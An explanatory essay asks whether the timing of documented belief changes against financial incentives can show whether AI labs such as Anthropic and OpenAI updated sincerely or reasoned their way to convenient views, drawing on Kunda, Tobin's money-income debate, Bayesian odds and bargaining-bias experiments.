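# Timing as evidence: did an AI lab change its view before or after the incentive arrived?

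## What the sequence test asks

The sequence test is a way to examine an organisation's claim that it has changed its mind. It applies when the organisation drops a commitment, explains that it now sees the matter differently, and stands to gain from the new view. To apply it, one looks for the dates of the new belief and the gain, and checks which came first. One could apply it to a politician or a drug company. It is relevant to AI labs because several of them have gone back on prominent promises since 2019, while the money on offer to them grew very quickly.

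An AI lab is an organisation whose main work is to develop new AI models. Examples are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, a division of Google. In March 2019, OpenAI had around 100 employees, divided among capabilities (what the systems can do), safety and policy, and it expected to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and supercomputers (OpenAI, 2019). Fortune (2019) pointed out that many of an independent lab's rivals belong to companies that own large cloud businesses, so they don't have to pay market rates for server time. An independent lab therefore has to keep raising outside money. The sums have grown since 2019, and OpenAI's valuation had reached $852 billion by May 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026).

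Labs also make public promises, often about how they will handle a technology their own leaders call dangerous. OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit whose research would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first company to publish such a policy, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, Anthropic would have to add stricter safeguards, and if it could not make its models safe, it would stop training more powerful ones.

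Anthropic (2026) says it bound itself like this because it hoped that a published requirement would push its growing staff to build safeguards faster, and that rival labs would copy the policy, which might then become an industry standard or a model for legislation. It also expected that if a model crossed a danger threshold, the company would have evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* describes the promise to halt training as a big part of the company's pitch to businesses and consumers. A lab can earn trust from the day it publishes a commitment, but it gives something up only later, if ever, when keeping the promise would mean delaying a product or turning down money.

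On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that no longer contains the promise to stop. The new version keeps a set of safeguards that Anthropic will pursue whatever other companies do, moves the more ambitious ones into recommendations for the whole industry, and adds public goals that Anthropic describes as targets to grade itself against, not hard commitments. Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. The first was that the thresholds had turned out to be blurry. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not establish that the risk is high. The second was that governments had moved slowly, and the third was that the safeguards for the most capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

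This is a change of view, in which a lab says it has moved from one belief to another and gives that as its reason for new conduct. Outside observers have read it in opposite ways. The GovAI researchers thought it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice, though they worried that other labs would use the change as an excuse. *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research nonprofit, put the same decision in a trend of labs weakening their safety commitments "as profit incentives grow". Both readings fit the text of the announcement, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

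### Updating, motivated reasoning and sincerity

The two readings correspond to two ways of arriving at a belief. Updating is changing a belief because of new evidence or argument. Motivated reasoning is reaching a conclusion because one wants it to be true, often without noticing. Incentives make a lab want a conclusion. An incentive is anything that makes a belief profitable or convenient to hold, such as funding, a contract, personal gain or pressure from rivals.

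Motivated reasoning, as the psychologist Ziva Kunda describes it in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), differs from lying. People who want a particular conclusion still try to be rational. They try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they can find enough support for it. The bias enters when they search their memory for facts and rules that favour the conclusion, which they sometimes combine into new beliefs that favour it too. For example, a person who wants to believe that she will do well academically recalls more of her successes than her failures, and perhaps works out a theory of why her personality suits her to study. She does not notice that she has used only part of what she knows, or that with a different wish she could have justified the opposite conclusion. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity", a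 phrase she borrows from two other psychologists.

Kunda argues that people cannot believe whatever they like, and that strong arguments often force them to accept conclusions they dislike. This makes it harder for an outsider to judge a lab. If people reach a convenient belief only when they can construct a respectable case for it, then a lab that has reasoned its way to a profitable conclusion will have respectable arguments to show. Every reason Anthropic gave in February 2026 could be accurate while the wish to stay in the race still influenced which reasons its leaders thought of and how heavily they weighed them. Questioning the leaders would not help much, since they could honestly report that they had followed the evidence.

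The sequence test bears on how a lab came to hold a belief. A lab whose new belief appeared after the money may still be sincere, and a belief with a suspect origin can still be correct. For example, Anthropic claims that one company cannot meet the highest security standards alone. Whether that is true depends on facts about security, and Anthropic supports the claim with a RAND report that describes the top level of protection as "currently not possible".

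Kunda also records an objection from the 1970s that applies to labs. Critics of the early research pointed out that someone may find a self-serving conclusion more plausible simply because it fits what he already believed, even if he has no wish for it to be true. They could explain every experiment of the time this way. An engineer who has always thought that larger models work better will find the case for raising more capital persuasive before any investor has spoken to him. Dates can help here, because he may well have written that belief down. But Kunda was writing about individuals, and "the lab's belief" is shorthand for what the people who made the decision believed, perhaps for different reasons.

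### The test and its four dates

The test consists of one question:

> Had the lab documented its new belief before the onset of the incentive that favours that belief?

"Documented" means recorded when the belief was held, for example in an email, a minute or a diary entry. A later statement of what someone used to think is much weaker evidence, since on Kunda's account wishes distort memory. The recorded belief must also be the one that the lab now gives as its reason. A minute in which directors worry about running out of money does not show that they had come to think a nonprofit was the wrong form for their work. The onset of the incentive is the moment from which it could have influenced belief, which may be long before anyone announces it. The incentive must also favour the belief in question, a condition that is easy to overlook when a dramatic event falls in the same week.

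If the record shows that the lab held the view before the incentive arrived, the incentive did not produce it, unless the people concerned expected the incentive. If the record does not show this, the incentive may have produced the view, or the lab may have changed its mind for good reasons and written nothing down. How much either finding should change an observer's opinion is a question of probability.

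The test requires keeping four dates separate: when people at the lab form the new belief, often over weeks or months; when someone records it; when the incentive begins, perhaps with a phone call from a possible customer; and when the lab announces its decision, which is usually the only date the public gets. A memo written at the time cannot predate the belief it records, so its date is the latest the belief can have formed, though it may have formed well before. Likewise, the day a lab announces a contract is the latest the incentive can have begun. Someone who compares two announcements does not know how much earlier the belief formed or the incentive began.

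Suppose that Pellworth, an invented lab, has promised to test every new model for six months before releasing it. In June 2024 it cuts the period to six weeks, saying that the later months of testing almost never turn up a new problem. At about the same time it announces a contract with a phone maker that wants a new model every quarter. The contract is the incentive, and the belief is that late testing finds little. That belief comes from Pellworth's head of testing, who decides how long testing lasts. The table gives three versions of the story.

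| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of testing forms the belief | September 2023 | September 2023 | March 2024 |
| She records it in a memo | November 2023 | April 2024 | April 2024 |
| Phone maker first calls | February 2024 | February 2024 | February 2024 |
| Pellworth announces the contract | June 3, 2024 | June 3, 2024 | June 10, 2024 |
| Pellworth announces shorter testing | June 10, 2024 | June 10, 2024 | June 3, 2024 |
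| Order of the announcements | Incentive first | Incentive first | Belief first |
| Order of the memo and the first call | Belief first | Incentive first | Incentive first |

In version A, a newspaper reader sees a contract, then a weaker safety rule a week later, and concludes that Pellworth sold out. The memo is evidence against this, because the head of testing wrote down her view in it three months before the phone maker called. In version C, Pellworth announces the shorter testing before the contract, so the change looks independent of it, although the head of testing came to her view a month after the talks began. A lab could arrange this order on purpose to look good, since it picks the dates of its own announcements. In version B, she formed her view before the call but wrote nothing down until April, so the test cannot show that her view was independent of the incentive, even though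 it was.

Journalists went by the announcement date when Anthropic changed its policy. Engadget's full headline placed the change "in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure campaign", and the dates were close. *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, a CNN story from that week by Duffy and Eadicicco, reported that the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had just given Anthropic a Friday deadline to roll back its safeguards or lose a $200 million contract. The story also quoted an unnamed source's view that the two matters were unrelated. That is weak evidence, but the content of the dispute also suggests they were unrelated. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over AI-controlled weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and another account in the same story said the company would not give way on either. Dropping a promise to pause training did not give the Pentagon what it was asking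 for. Anthropic also published a roadmap and a first risk report alongside the new policy, which would have taken more than a day or two to write.

Pressure from rivals is a better candidate for the incentive. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In this case, competition is therefore both the lab's reason and what makes that reason convenient. It also has no obvious start date to compare with the date of a memo.

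Three difficulties remain even when the dates are right. People respond to incentives they expect, so a lab's leaders can drift towards a profitable belief before anyone has offered them anything. Labs negotiate with investors and customers in private, so the first conversation about a deal may take place months before its announcement. And people often change their minds in unrecorded conversations, so a belief may have no date.

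OpenAI's change of corporate structure is the main case for the test because the change was large and the money followed soon after. In March 2019 the lab, until then a nonprofit, announced a capped-profit company that limited investors' returns and remained under a nonprofit's control. In July it announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft (OpenAI, 2019). Elon Musk, a co-founder, later sued over the lab's turn to profit, but in May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, so the court never ruled on whether OpenAI had abandoned its founding mission (Mondaq, *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, 2026).

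## What the order of events can and cannot prove

A cause cannot come after its effect. If Pellworth's head of testing concluded in September that late tests find little, a phone call the following February did not put the idea into her head. The sequence test depends on that truism, but getting from it to a conclusion about a lab takes several further assumptions. As a list of premises, the argument runs:

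1. An incentive cannot create a belief that formed when the incentive was neither present nor expected.
2. The record shows that people at the lab held the belief by a certain date.
3. The incentive was neither present nor expected until after that date.
4. The belief in the record is the one that later moved the lab to act.

The four premises together imply that the incentive did not create the belief the lab acted on. If one of them is false, or nobody can show that it is true, the conclusion may still be right, but the dates no longer prove it.

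### What each premise requires

Without the word "expected", the first premise would be easy to deny, because the hope of an offer can influence a belief just as the offer itself can. An incentive also counts as "present" only for people who know of it or suspect it. If an investor privately decides in January to back a lab and tells nobody there until March, the incentive begins for the lab's staff in March, unless they were already hoping for it.

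This premise concerns how a belief forms, not why a lab acts on it. In the version of the Pellworth story where the head of testing writes her memo in November 2023, three months before the phone maker calls, the phone maker does not cause her belief. Yet Pellworth kept its six-month testing period all winter and cut it only in June 2024, a week after it announced the contract. Perhaps her managers ignored the memo until a customer gave them a reason to reconsider it. A critic who says that Pellworth sold out may mean this, and the memo does not rebut that charge.

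To satisfy the second premise, an investigator needs a reliably dated document in which someone states the belief. A note that mentions cutting the tests to six weeks as one option shows that somebody thought of the idea, but it takes a sentence such as "the last four months have found nothing serious since 2021" to show that somebody believed it.

The third premise is usually the hardest to support because it is a negative, and no single email can prove that nobody had a customer in mind. An investigator can only collect documents that people would have written differently if they had expected the money, such as a budget for the coming year with no new income in it. She also has to consider every incentive that favours the belief, including those that never made the news. Suppose a rival of Pellworth's had been releasing a model every two months since the summer of 2023. That pressure would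 favour shorter testing as much as the phone contract does, and it would have existed before the memo. The dates would then rule out the contract as an influence, but not the rival.

For the fourth premise to hold, the early belief and the later one must have the same content, and the people who held it must be the people who decided. A general remark that testing has diminishing returns does not show that its writer thought six weeks were enough. The identity of the writer matters more as a lab grows. If each employee of a 100-person lab, about the size of OpenAI in March 2019, independently has a 2% chance of having written down a particular opinion before a deal arrives, the chance that at least one of them did is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. So a lab that searches its archive for an early statement of almost any view will probably find one, whatever its directors' actual reasons were.

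### How courts use the order of events

American judges have weighed a similar argument for decades. The law forbids employers to punish workers for complaining of discrimination. The worker has to show that the complaint caused the punishment, and often her main evidence is that the punishment came soon after the complaint.

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), a worker sued the district on April 1, 1997, and on April 10 her supervisor suggested transferring her. The supervisor learned of the lawsuit only on April 11, according to Gertken's *Causation in Retaliation Claims* (2003), and the district had been considering the transfer before it knew of the suit. The Court held that when an employer proceeds "along lines previously contemplated, though not yet definitively determined", this "is no evidence whatever of causality" (quoted in Second Circuit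 Civil Rights Blog, 2022).

Lower courts apply the rule even when the timing looks damning. Dr. Seema Nambiar filed a discrimination charge on March 16, 2016, and her medical practice dismissed her several days later. But the practice had told her in January to sign a revised contract and in February to sign or lose her job, and five days before the charge it was already looking for her replacement. According to the Second Circuit Civil Rights Blog, she lost her retaliation claim on appeal in October 2025 because the dismissal was under way before she complained. A federal district judge in Washington, D.C., reasoned the same way in *Salak v. Pruitt* (2017), where the Environmental Protection Agency had decided to transfer an employee before he invoked his rights.

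The rule in *Breeden* is easier to satisfy than the sequence test, and meeting it proves less. An employer need only have been considering the transfer, whereas a lab that points to its early thinking must show that it had already reached a view. Most AI labs have considered taking more money or testing for less time, so having considered it is weak evidence. The Court also said that the timing was no evidence of retaliation, which is a weaker claim than saying it was evidence of innocence.

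The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces these rules, cites a 2010 appeal ruling that an employer illegally retaliates if it dismisses someone sooner than planned because she complained. Against a private employer, the worker has to show that the dismissal would not have happened without the retaliatory motive, though it need not have been the only motive. One could ask the same about Pellworth, and the November memo does not settle whether the company would have shortened its tests in June 2024 if the phone maker had never called.

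### When the incentive comes first

In another version of the Pellworth story, the phone maker calls in February 2024 and the head of testing comes to her view in March. The premises don't show that the call produced the view, because they support conclusions only about beliefs formed before the incentive arrived.

The late belief could be innocent if something else caused both the belief and the incentive. In one such case, Pellworth's engineers finish an automated tool in January 2024 that finds in two days most of the faults that used to take months to find, and they present it at a conference. An executive at the phone maker hears the talk, realises that a lab with such a tool could deliver a new model every quarter, and calls in February. Meanwhile the head of testing runs the tool on Pellworth's older models, and by March she can see that the later months of testing add little. The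 incentive came before the belief, but the tool caused both.

A belief and an incentive can appear together because a third factor produced both. Statisticians call such a factor a common cause, and AI labs are likely to meet many of them. A technical advance, for instance, changes what researchers think is possible or necessary, and it also attracts investors. Anthropic's first reason for dropping its promise to stop training, that its danger thresholds had turned out to be blurry, may be an example. The progress that blurred the thresholds would also have made the models more valuable and the race with rivals more intense. If so, the new belief and the stronger incentive would probably have appeared together whether or not the incentive influenced anyone.

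An incentive can also cause a belief without biasing it. Suppose the phone maker's call prompts the head of testing to check, for the first time, how many faults the last four months of testing have found, and she finds almost none. She would not have looked without the call, so the incentive helps explain her belief, but her evidence is as good as if she had looked out of curiosity. The remaining worry is that she might not have searched as hard for evidence on the other side.

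### Tobin's two economies

Economists argued over this kind of inference for much of the 1960s. In a 1963 history of American money, Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz found that rises and falls in the money supply always came before rises and falls in national income. They took this as support for their theory that money drives the business cycle. Keynesian economists, who put more weight on business and government spending, doubted that the timing supported the theory.

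The most famous reply was James Tobin's *Money and Income: Post Hoc Ergo Propter Hoc?* (1969), published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 1970. The Latin means "after this, therefore because of this". Tobin, a Keynesian at Yale, built two imaginary economies, one in which money has no effect on income and one in which money drives income, as Friedman believed. He then worked out the timing that each would produce.

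HET Website's *The Money-Income Causality Debate*, a page on the history of economic thought, explains how money can move before income even in an economy where money has no effect on income. When income rises, the government collects more tax, so its deficit shrinks and it pays off debt. The public holds that debt as part of its wealth and keeps some of its wealth as money. As this wealth shrinks, people want less money, and the central bank, which supplies whatever amount they want, lets the total fall. Money therefore starts to fall while income is still rising.

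A small example shows the lead. The figures are invented, and the model is much simpler than Tobin's. Income rises and falls over eight years because businesses become more and then less willing to invest. The government's budget balances when income is 200, and the deficit grows by 1 for every 2 that income falls below 200. People hold half of the government's debt in the form of money.

| Year | Income | Government deficit | Debt at year's end | Money at year's end |
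|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| 2 | 208 | −4 (a surplus) | 56 | 28 |
| 3 | 212 | −6 | 50 | 25 |
| 4 | 208 | −4 | 46 | 23 |
| 5 | 200 | 0 | 46 | 23 |
| 6 | 192 | 4 | 50 | 25 |
| 7 | 188 | 6 | 56 | 28 |
| 8 | 192 | 4 | 60 | 30 |

After year 8 the cycle starts again. Money peaks in year 1 and income in year 3, then money bottoms out in year 5 and income in year 7. Someone who saw only the columns for income and money would notice that money always turns two years before income, and might well advise the central bank to control income by controlling money. That wouldn't work, because in this economy income determines money.

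The result was more embarrassing for Friedman in Tobin's other economy, where money does drive income and people decide how much money to hold based on the income they expect over the long run. Its leads and lags did not match those Friedman and Schwartz had found. At a conference on Nantucket in 1969, Tobin said that the economy in which money does not affect income "superficially looks much more like money causing income" than the one in which it does. He concluded that timing is "no evidence about causation whatsoever", and reported Friedman's answer that he knew better than to treat it as evidence.

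Tobin's objection to Friedman's method need not have come from dislike of the conclusion. Hammond (2009), in *Post Hoc Ergo Propter Hoc*, points out that John Culbertson had accused Friedman of relying on spurious correlation a decade before Tobin objected, although Culbertson's own view of the importance of money was close to Friedman's.

Tobin showed that one cannot infer that money moved income just because money moved first. For the same reason, one cannot infer that a contract produced a lab's belief just because the contract came first. But the sequence test uses order to rule a cause out, and his two imaginary economies in which money moves first don't count against that. Taken literally, Tobin's verdict would invalidate the sequence test too, but it goes further than his example supports.

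An incentive that arrived after a lab changed its view may still have caused the change, because people act on what they expect. The British economist Nicholas Kaldor is supposed to have joked that he had discovered the cause of Christmas, after noticing that the money supply surges in December and declines in January. The money supply rises before Christmas because people know Christmas is coming. Similarly, a memo influenced by a deal can be dated before the deal if the people who wrote it expected one.

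The order of events is also harder to interpret when they repeat. In the table, every peak in income comes after one peak in money and before another, so which came first depends on where one starts counting. Similarly, if a lab raises money every year or so, its leaders will have recorded almost any belief after one round of funding and before the next. Showing that a belief came before the latest round therefore proves little, because the need for capital has no clear beginning.

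### Looking for the common cause

In 1972 Christopher Sims applied a method from another economist, Clive Granger, to the argument about money. The method tests whether the past values of one series improve predictions of a second series based on the second's own past. Sims found that past money helped to predict income but past income did not help to predict money, which favoured Friedman. Because the method compared only two series, it could not reveal a common influence on both. Sims moved the argument forward in 1980 by adding interest rates and prices. For the years after the Second World War, HET Website reports, interest rates then accounted for most of the effect on output that economists had credited to money.

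An outsider who studies a lab seldom has enough data for statistics like these, but she can copy the approach. She can look for other events shortly before both the new belief and the new money, and establish their dates. Then she can look for people who saw the same events but had nothing to gain. The EEOC recommends a similar comparison in retaliation cases, where an investigator asks whether the employer was more lenient with a worker who committed the same offence but had not complained. In the Pellworth story, the useful comparison would be with university researchers who used the same testing tool. If they also decided that six weeks were enough, the tool is a good explanation of the belief, but if only people with a customer waiting decided this, the customer is a better one. Both explanations may be partly true, since a real discovery can persuade everyone that shorter tests are reasonable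 while the contract determines how short they become.

Some causes cannot be detected from timing. *Granger-Causality and Stabilization Policy*, a paper that extends Tobin's, describes economies in which the central bank uses money to steady output, yet past money does not help to predict output. Similarly, a good thermostat keeps a room's temperature so steady that nobody could detect the heating from the temperature record. An incentive can also hold a belief in place. Suppose that in the spring of 2024 Pellworth's late tests begin to find serious faults again. A tester with no customer waiting would drop her view, but the head of testing finds reasons to discount the new results and keeps hers. Her November memo still proves that the contract did not create the belief, but by June the contract is the reason she still holds it.

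### How far a record should move an observer

Because any of the premises can be false, an early record is better treated as evidence than as proof. Its strength as evidence depends on how likely such a record would be under each explanation. The figures in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Suppose 200 labs have each dropped a commitment and profited from it. In 100 of them the leaders updated, and in the other 100 they engaged in motivated reasoning. An observer who knows nothing else about one of these labs should put the chance of updating at 50%. Now suppose a search finds an early record of the new belief in 40 of the labs that updated and in 10 of those that did not. If all four premises always held, none of the labs that did not update would have such a record. In those 10 labs, a premise failed without anyone noticing. Perhaps the leaders expected the money,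 or the document records the opinion of someone who had no part in the decision.

The search finds 50 records, 40 of them from labs that updated. An observer who learns that a lab has an early record should therefore raise her estimate of the chance that it updated from 50% to 80%. Of the 150 labs with no record, 60 updated, so learning that a lab has none should lower her estimate only to 40%.

The same calculation is simpler with odds. The new odds are the starting odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other. For an early record, the ratio is 40% divided by 10%, or 4, so even odds become 4 to 1. For the absence of an early record, the ratio is 60% divided by 90%, or two thirds, so even odds become 2 to 3. The absence moves the odds less because most labs have no early record under either explanation.

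A record is weaker evidence if leaders often expect the money before it arrives, because more of the labs with motivated reasoning will then have documents that predate it. If their number rises from 10 to 30, the likelihood ratio falls to 40/30, and finding a record raises the chance of updating only to 57%. Finding no record lowers it to 46%, so the search provides little evidence either way. The table compares these cases with two others, and every row starts from even odds.

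| Case | Record exists if the leaders updated | Record exists if the reasoning was motivated | Chance of updating if a record turns up | Chance of updating if none does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 40% | 10% | 80% | 40% |
| Leaders often expect the money | 40% | 30% | 57% | 46% |
| All premises certain to hold | 40% | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| Nearly complete archive | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |

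The last row matters for labs that have been through a lawsuit. Once a judge has made a company hand over years of email, a belief its leaders held early would probably have left a trace, so finding none is strong evidence that they didn't hold it then. A journalist who has seen only two blog posts and an interview is in the first row at best, and can conclude very little from finding no mention of the belief.

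The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. Someone who starts out thinking that one such lab in five is updating should move to 50% after finding a record in the first example, and someone who starts at four in five should move to 94%. Both have responded correctly to the same document but still disagree, so a single early memo is unlikely to settle an argument between a lab and its critics.

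It also matters who searched the files. A lab under suspicion has a strong incentive to publish an early memo that helps its case and withhold the others. If it could easily search its files but publishes no helpful memo, that is stronger evidence that none exists than the lack of a memo from files nobody has searched. If it does publish one, outsiders need to know how many other documents its lawyers read before choosing it, and whether any of those record the opposite opinion.

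## Experiments on learning the incentive before or after judging

An early memo helps a lab's case only if people judge differently before they know what they stand to gain. Nobody can rerun a lab's history with the customer's phone call coming later, but an experimenter can give volunteers the same evidence and the same stakes, and randomly choose who learns the stakes before forming an opinion. Random assignment also tends to balance other differences between the groups, so a common cause, like the one in Tobin's imaginary economy, is unlikely to mislead the experimenter.

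### A motorcycle accident in Texas

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues, 1995) reports the experiment closest to the sequence test. Autor's MIT lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), describe the design. Students worked in pairs on a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist (the plaintiff) demanded $100,000 from a car driver (the defendant), with one student in each role. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knew the other had the same pages. The researchers had also given the material to a Texas judge, who awarded the motorcyclist $30,560, but the students did not know this figure.

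The defendant received $10 to bargain with, and every $10,000 of settlement cost him $1. The pair had 30 minutes, and each of them submitted an offer every five minutes. If the offers overlapped, the case settled at the midpoint. If not, each lost $5,000 in imaginary legal fees, or 50 cents. A pair that never agreed had to accept the judge's award and pay $25,000 each in total fees. A pair that settled at the judge's figure in the first round would have gone home with $3.06 and $6.94, while a deadlocked pair would have lost half the money to fees and gone home with 56 cents and $4.44.

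Before bargaining, each student wrote down a guess at what the judge had awarded, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000, and an estimate of what a neutral third party would think fair. The researchers varied when the students learned their side. Some learned it before they read the file and made these judgments. The others learned it afterward, just before the bargaining started.

McAdams (1998), a law professor reviewing experiments on legal bargaining, reports that 94% of pairs settled when they learned their side after reading, compared with 72% when they learned it before. The participants were graduate students in business, law and public policy. Plaintiffs and defendants disagreed about the fair settlement and the judge's award only if they had known their side while reading. Autor notes that after accounting for these differences in perception, the order no longer seems to affect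 settlement, so it apparently worked by changing what the students believed.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers shows why they needed to vary the order. In 1993 they told every student which side he was on before he read the file. On average, plaintiffs predicted an award $14,527 higher than defendants did and put the fair settlement $17,709 higher. Pairs who were further apart settled less often. But a combative student might both read the file in his own favour and refuse to compromise, so temperament could explain the deadlock without the biased reading causing it. Randomly choosing whether students learn their side before or after reading removes that explanation, because each group then has about as many combative students.

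According to Autor, the hypothesis behind the design is that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. If that is right, it is the best available reason to care about Pellworth's November memo, because the February phone call would have had to work against a settled estimate.

However, even if the students who read first guessed that they would have to argue for someone, they could not guess for whom, so no expectation could bias their reading. The head of a lab can usually guess which side an incentive will favor, so a memo written before a contract is weaker evidence than the 94% might suggest.

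### A smaller effect in the replication

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Participants again settled less often when they knew their role before they studied the case, but the effect was substantially smaller than in 1995. Their Bayesian analysis, which divides credibility between competing hypotheses according to how well each predicted the data, gave most of the credibility to the null model, in which the order makes no difference. Hippel and Hoeppner attribute this to the smaller effect they found in such a controlled setting, and they consider their replication a success.

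That verdict is generous. The result agrees with the original on the direction of the effect and on the mechanism, since knowing their role affected participants entirely by changing how they weighed the legal arguments. But the null model still came out ahead, so the result is a poor basis for estimating how much the order matters. The gap between 94% and 72% is better read as the top of a plausible range than as its middle.

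The size of the effect matters most for a lab that fails the sequence test, meaning that its belief formed after the money arrived. Such a belief deserves suspicion if learning the incentive first changes judgment a great deal, but if the change is slight, most such beliefs would have formed anyway. Even in the original experiment, 72% of the pairs who knew their side from the start reached agreement.

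### Expecting a gain is enough

The students who knew their side wrote down their two judgments before they had bargained or earned anything from the case. Knowing which outcome would pay them later was enough to make the two sides' estimates differ. The students had little reason to bluff, since the researchers paid them for accuracy and, in the 1993 version, also promised that the other side would not see the estimates.

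The gain doesn't have to be money either. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann 2020), the only stake was a classroom role. Spamann used data from 391 students in six semesters of a business law course at two leading American law schools. In groups of three, the students held mock Supreme Court arguments in *U.S. v. Newman*, an insider trading case. One spoke for the government, which wanted the Court to restore two convictions, one spoke for Newman, a hedge fund manager, and one acted as a justice. Roles were random or close to it, and in most semesters they followed the alphabetical order of surnames within each group. After the argument, everyone answered an anonymous survey asking who would win.

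More than 50% of the students who had spoken for the government predicted that the government would win, compared with fewer than 20% of those who had spoken for Newman. The students who had acted as justices fell in between. Men and women were about equally biased and equally confident.

In five of the six semesters, the students had read and discussed the basic law of insider trading before they learned their role. They then had 15 to 30 minutes with about 1,200 words on the case, and 10 minutes to argue it. Knowing the general subject beforehand did not protect them. The Texas students who read first did better, perhaps because they had committed themselves to an estimate on the exact question. The two experiments differ in too many other ways for a clean comparison, but if that explanation is right, a lab gets little credit for having studied the general subject before the money came.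 For example, a 2022 Pellworth report on the theory of software testing would not have protected anyone's opinion about six weeks.

Spamann also compared these semesters with one in which students learned their role five days in advance, before they had read any of the law. The gap between the sides was larger when students had only half an hour with their role. The comparison was not randomized, and the five-day group also had a longer reading and more time to argue. Still, nothing in it suggests that an incentive needs months to work. So if Pellworth's head of testing had written her memo on the afternoon of the phone maker's first call, the memo would already be suspect.

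Under Spamann's definition of bias, we cannot tell which side was biased, because nobody knows the true probability that the government would have won. The experiment shows only that people with the same information gave different answers depending on their role, so at least one side was wrong. Perhaps only Newman's advocates were biased, or perhaps both sides were. Likewise, when a lab's leaders and its critics read the same evidence differently, the disagreement alone does not show who is biased. Some of the critics are rivals or litigants with roles of their own.

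### The bias outlasts its cause

Spamann's students made their predictions after they had finished arguing, when they had nothing left to win, and they still favoured the side they had just represented. Spamann credits Engel and Glöckner with the observation that this is hard to explain with theories in which people distort their views because they want something. In *Role Induced Bias in Court* (2014), Engel and Glöckner had participants sketch the pleadings in a criminal case as an intern for the prosecution or the defence, and the bias continued after participants gave up the role. That fits better with coherence-based reasoning, in which people adjust their reading of each piece of evidence until the pieces support one another and the conclusion they are moving towards. On this account, people keep the conclusion even after the reason they first moved towards it is gone.

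So a lab cannot clear itself by pointing out that it kept its new view after the contract ended. Suppose the phone maker cancels in 2025 and Pellworth still tests for six weeks. The staff may have learned that six weeks are enough, or they may have spent a year interpreting every test report to fit the view they adopted in the spring of 2024.

Appeals to fairness do not reduce the bias much. Spamann showed half the students in the last two semesters a reminder that they had been advocates and should now answer as a "neutral, sober observer", and it had no detectable effect. Engel and Glockner describe an experiment by three other psychologists in which people investigated a case of cheating at a university, on behalf of either the university or the student. They were told to be fair and objective, but their judgments still leaned towards the side they worked for. Money does not seem to help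 either. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) reports that Engel and Glockner offered participants €100 for correctly predicting the court's ruling, and that the bias did not shrink.

Making people argue against their own side has worked better. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) reran the Texas case with 98 business students, whose results counted towards a course grade. All learned their side before reading the case, and half then had to list the weaknesses of their own position before predicting the award.

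| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average number of five-minute rounds | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |
| Plaintiff's predicted award minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |

The result rests on small numbers, since nine pairs failed to settle without the list and one failed with it. In separate work, the same researchers had only told people about the bias, which changed nothing. Participants expected their opponents to be biased but apparently thought they were immune themselves. A lab's assurance that its leaders are aware of their conflict of interest is therefore very weak evidence that they overcame it.

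Stark and Milyavsky tested the list on 468 students from twelve American law schools, each randomly assigned to represent one side in a simulated injury case. Listing weaknesses reduced the bias in the students' predictions of what a judge would do, but did not remove the bias in what they thought a fair settlement would be. Many changes of view at labs combine a prediction with a judgment of this kind. For example, the prediction that late testing finds few faults can be checked, but whether six weeks are enough also depends on how much risk is acceptable. A list of counterarguments may not remove the incentive's effect on that judgment.

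Another team tried the list with practising lawyers on their real cases and could not reproduce its benefit. According to Stark and Milyavsky, that team suggested that people who are more invested in an outcome may resist correction more. Lab founders with years of work and a large shareholding are more like those lawyers than like students bargaining over a few dollars.

### From students to companies

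These experiments lasted minutes or days, and nearly all the participants were students who judged alone. People at a lab discuss their decisions with each other over months or years, with far more at stake. No experiment has randomly assigned companies to learn of a contract early or late, so applying these results to labs has to rest on weaker evidence.

Experience does not seem to reduce the bias. Stark and Milyavsky cite a 2008 study by Randall Kiser and colleagues of about 2,000 civil trials in California. In 61% of the cases the plaintiff had turned down a settlement offer better than the eventual verdict, and in 24% the defendant had. The defendants' mistakes were rarer but cost $1.14 million on average, against $43,100 for the plaintiffs'. Lawyers with more years of practice, or from better law schools, did not make fewer errors. But the study covers only disputes that reached trial,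 where somebody is most likely to have misjudged, and nobody assigned these lawyers to their clients. Spamann makes a related point about observational studies of lawyers, who choose which side to work for.

Many AI researchers probably held the convenient belief before they chose their employer, so a lab's staff may look more influenced by incentives than they are. Kunda's critics raised the same possibility about prior beliefs. The experiments rule out this explanation by assigning sides at random.

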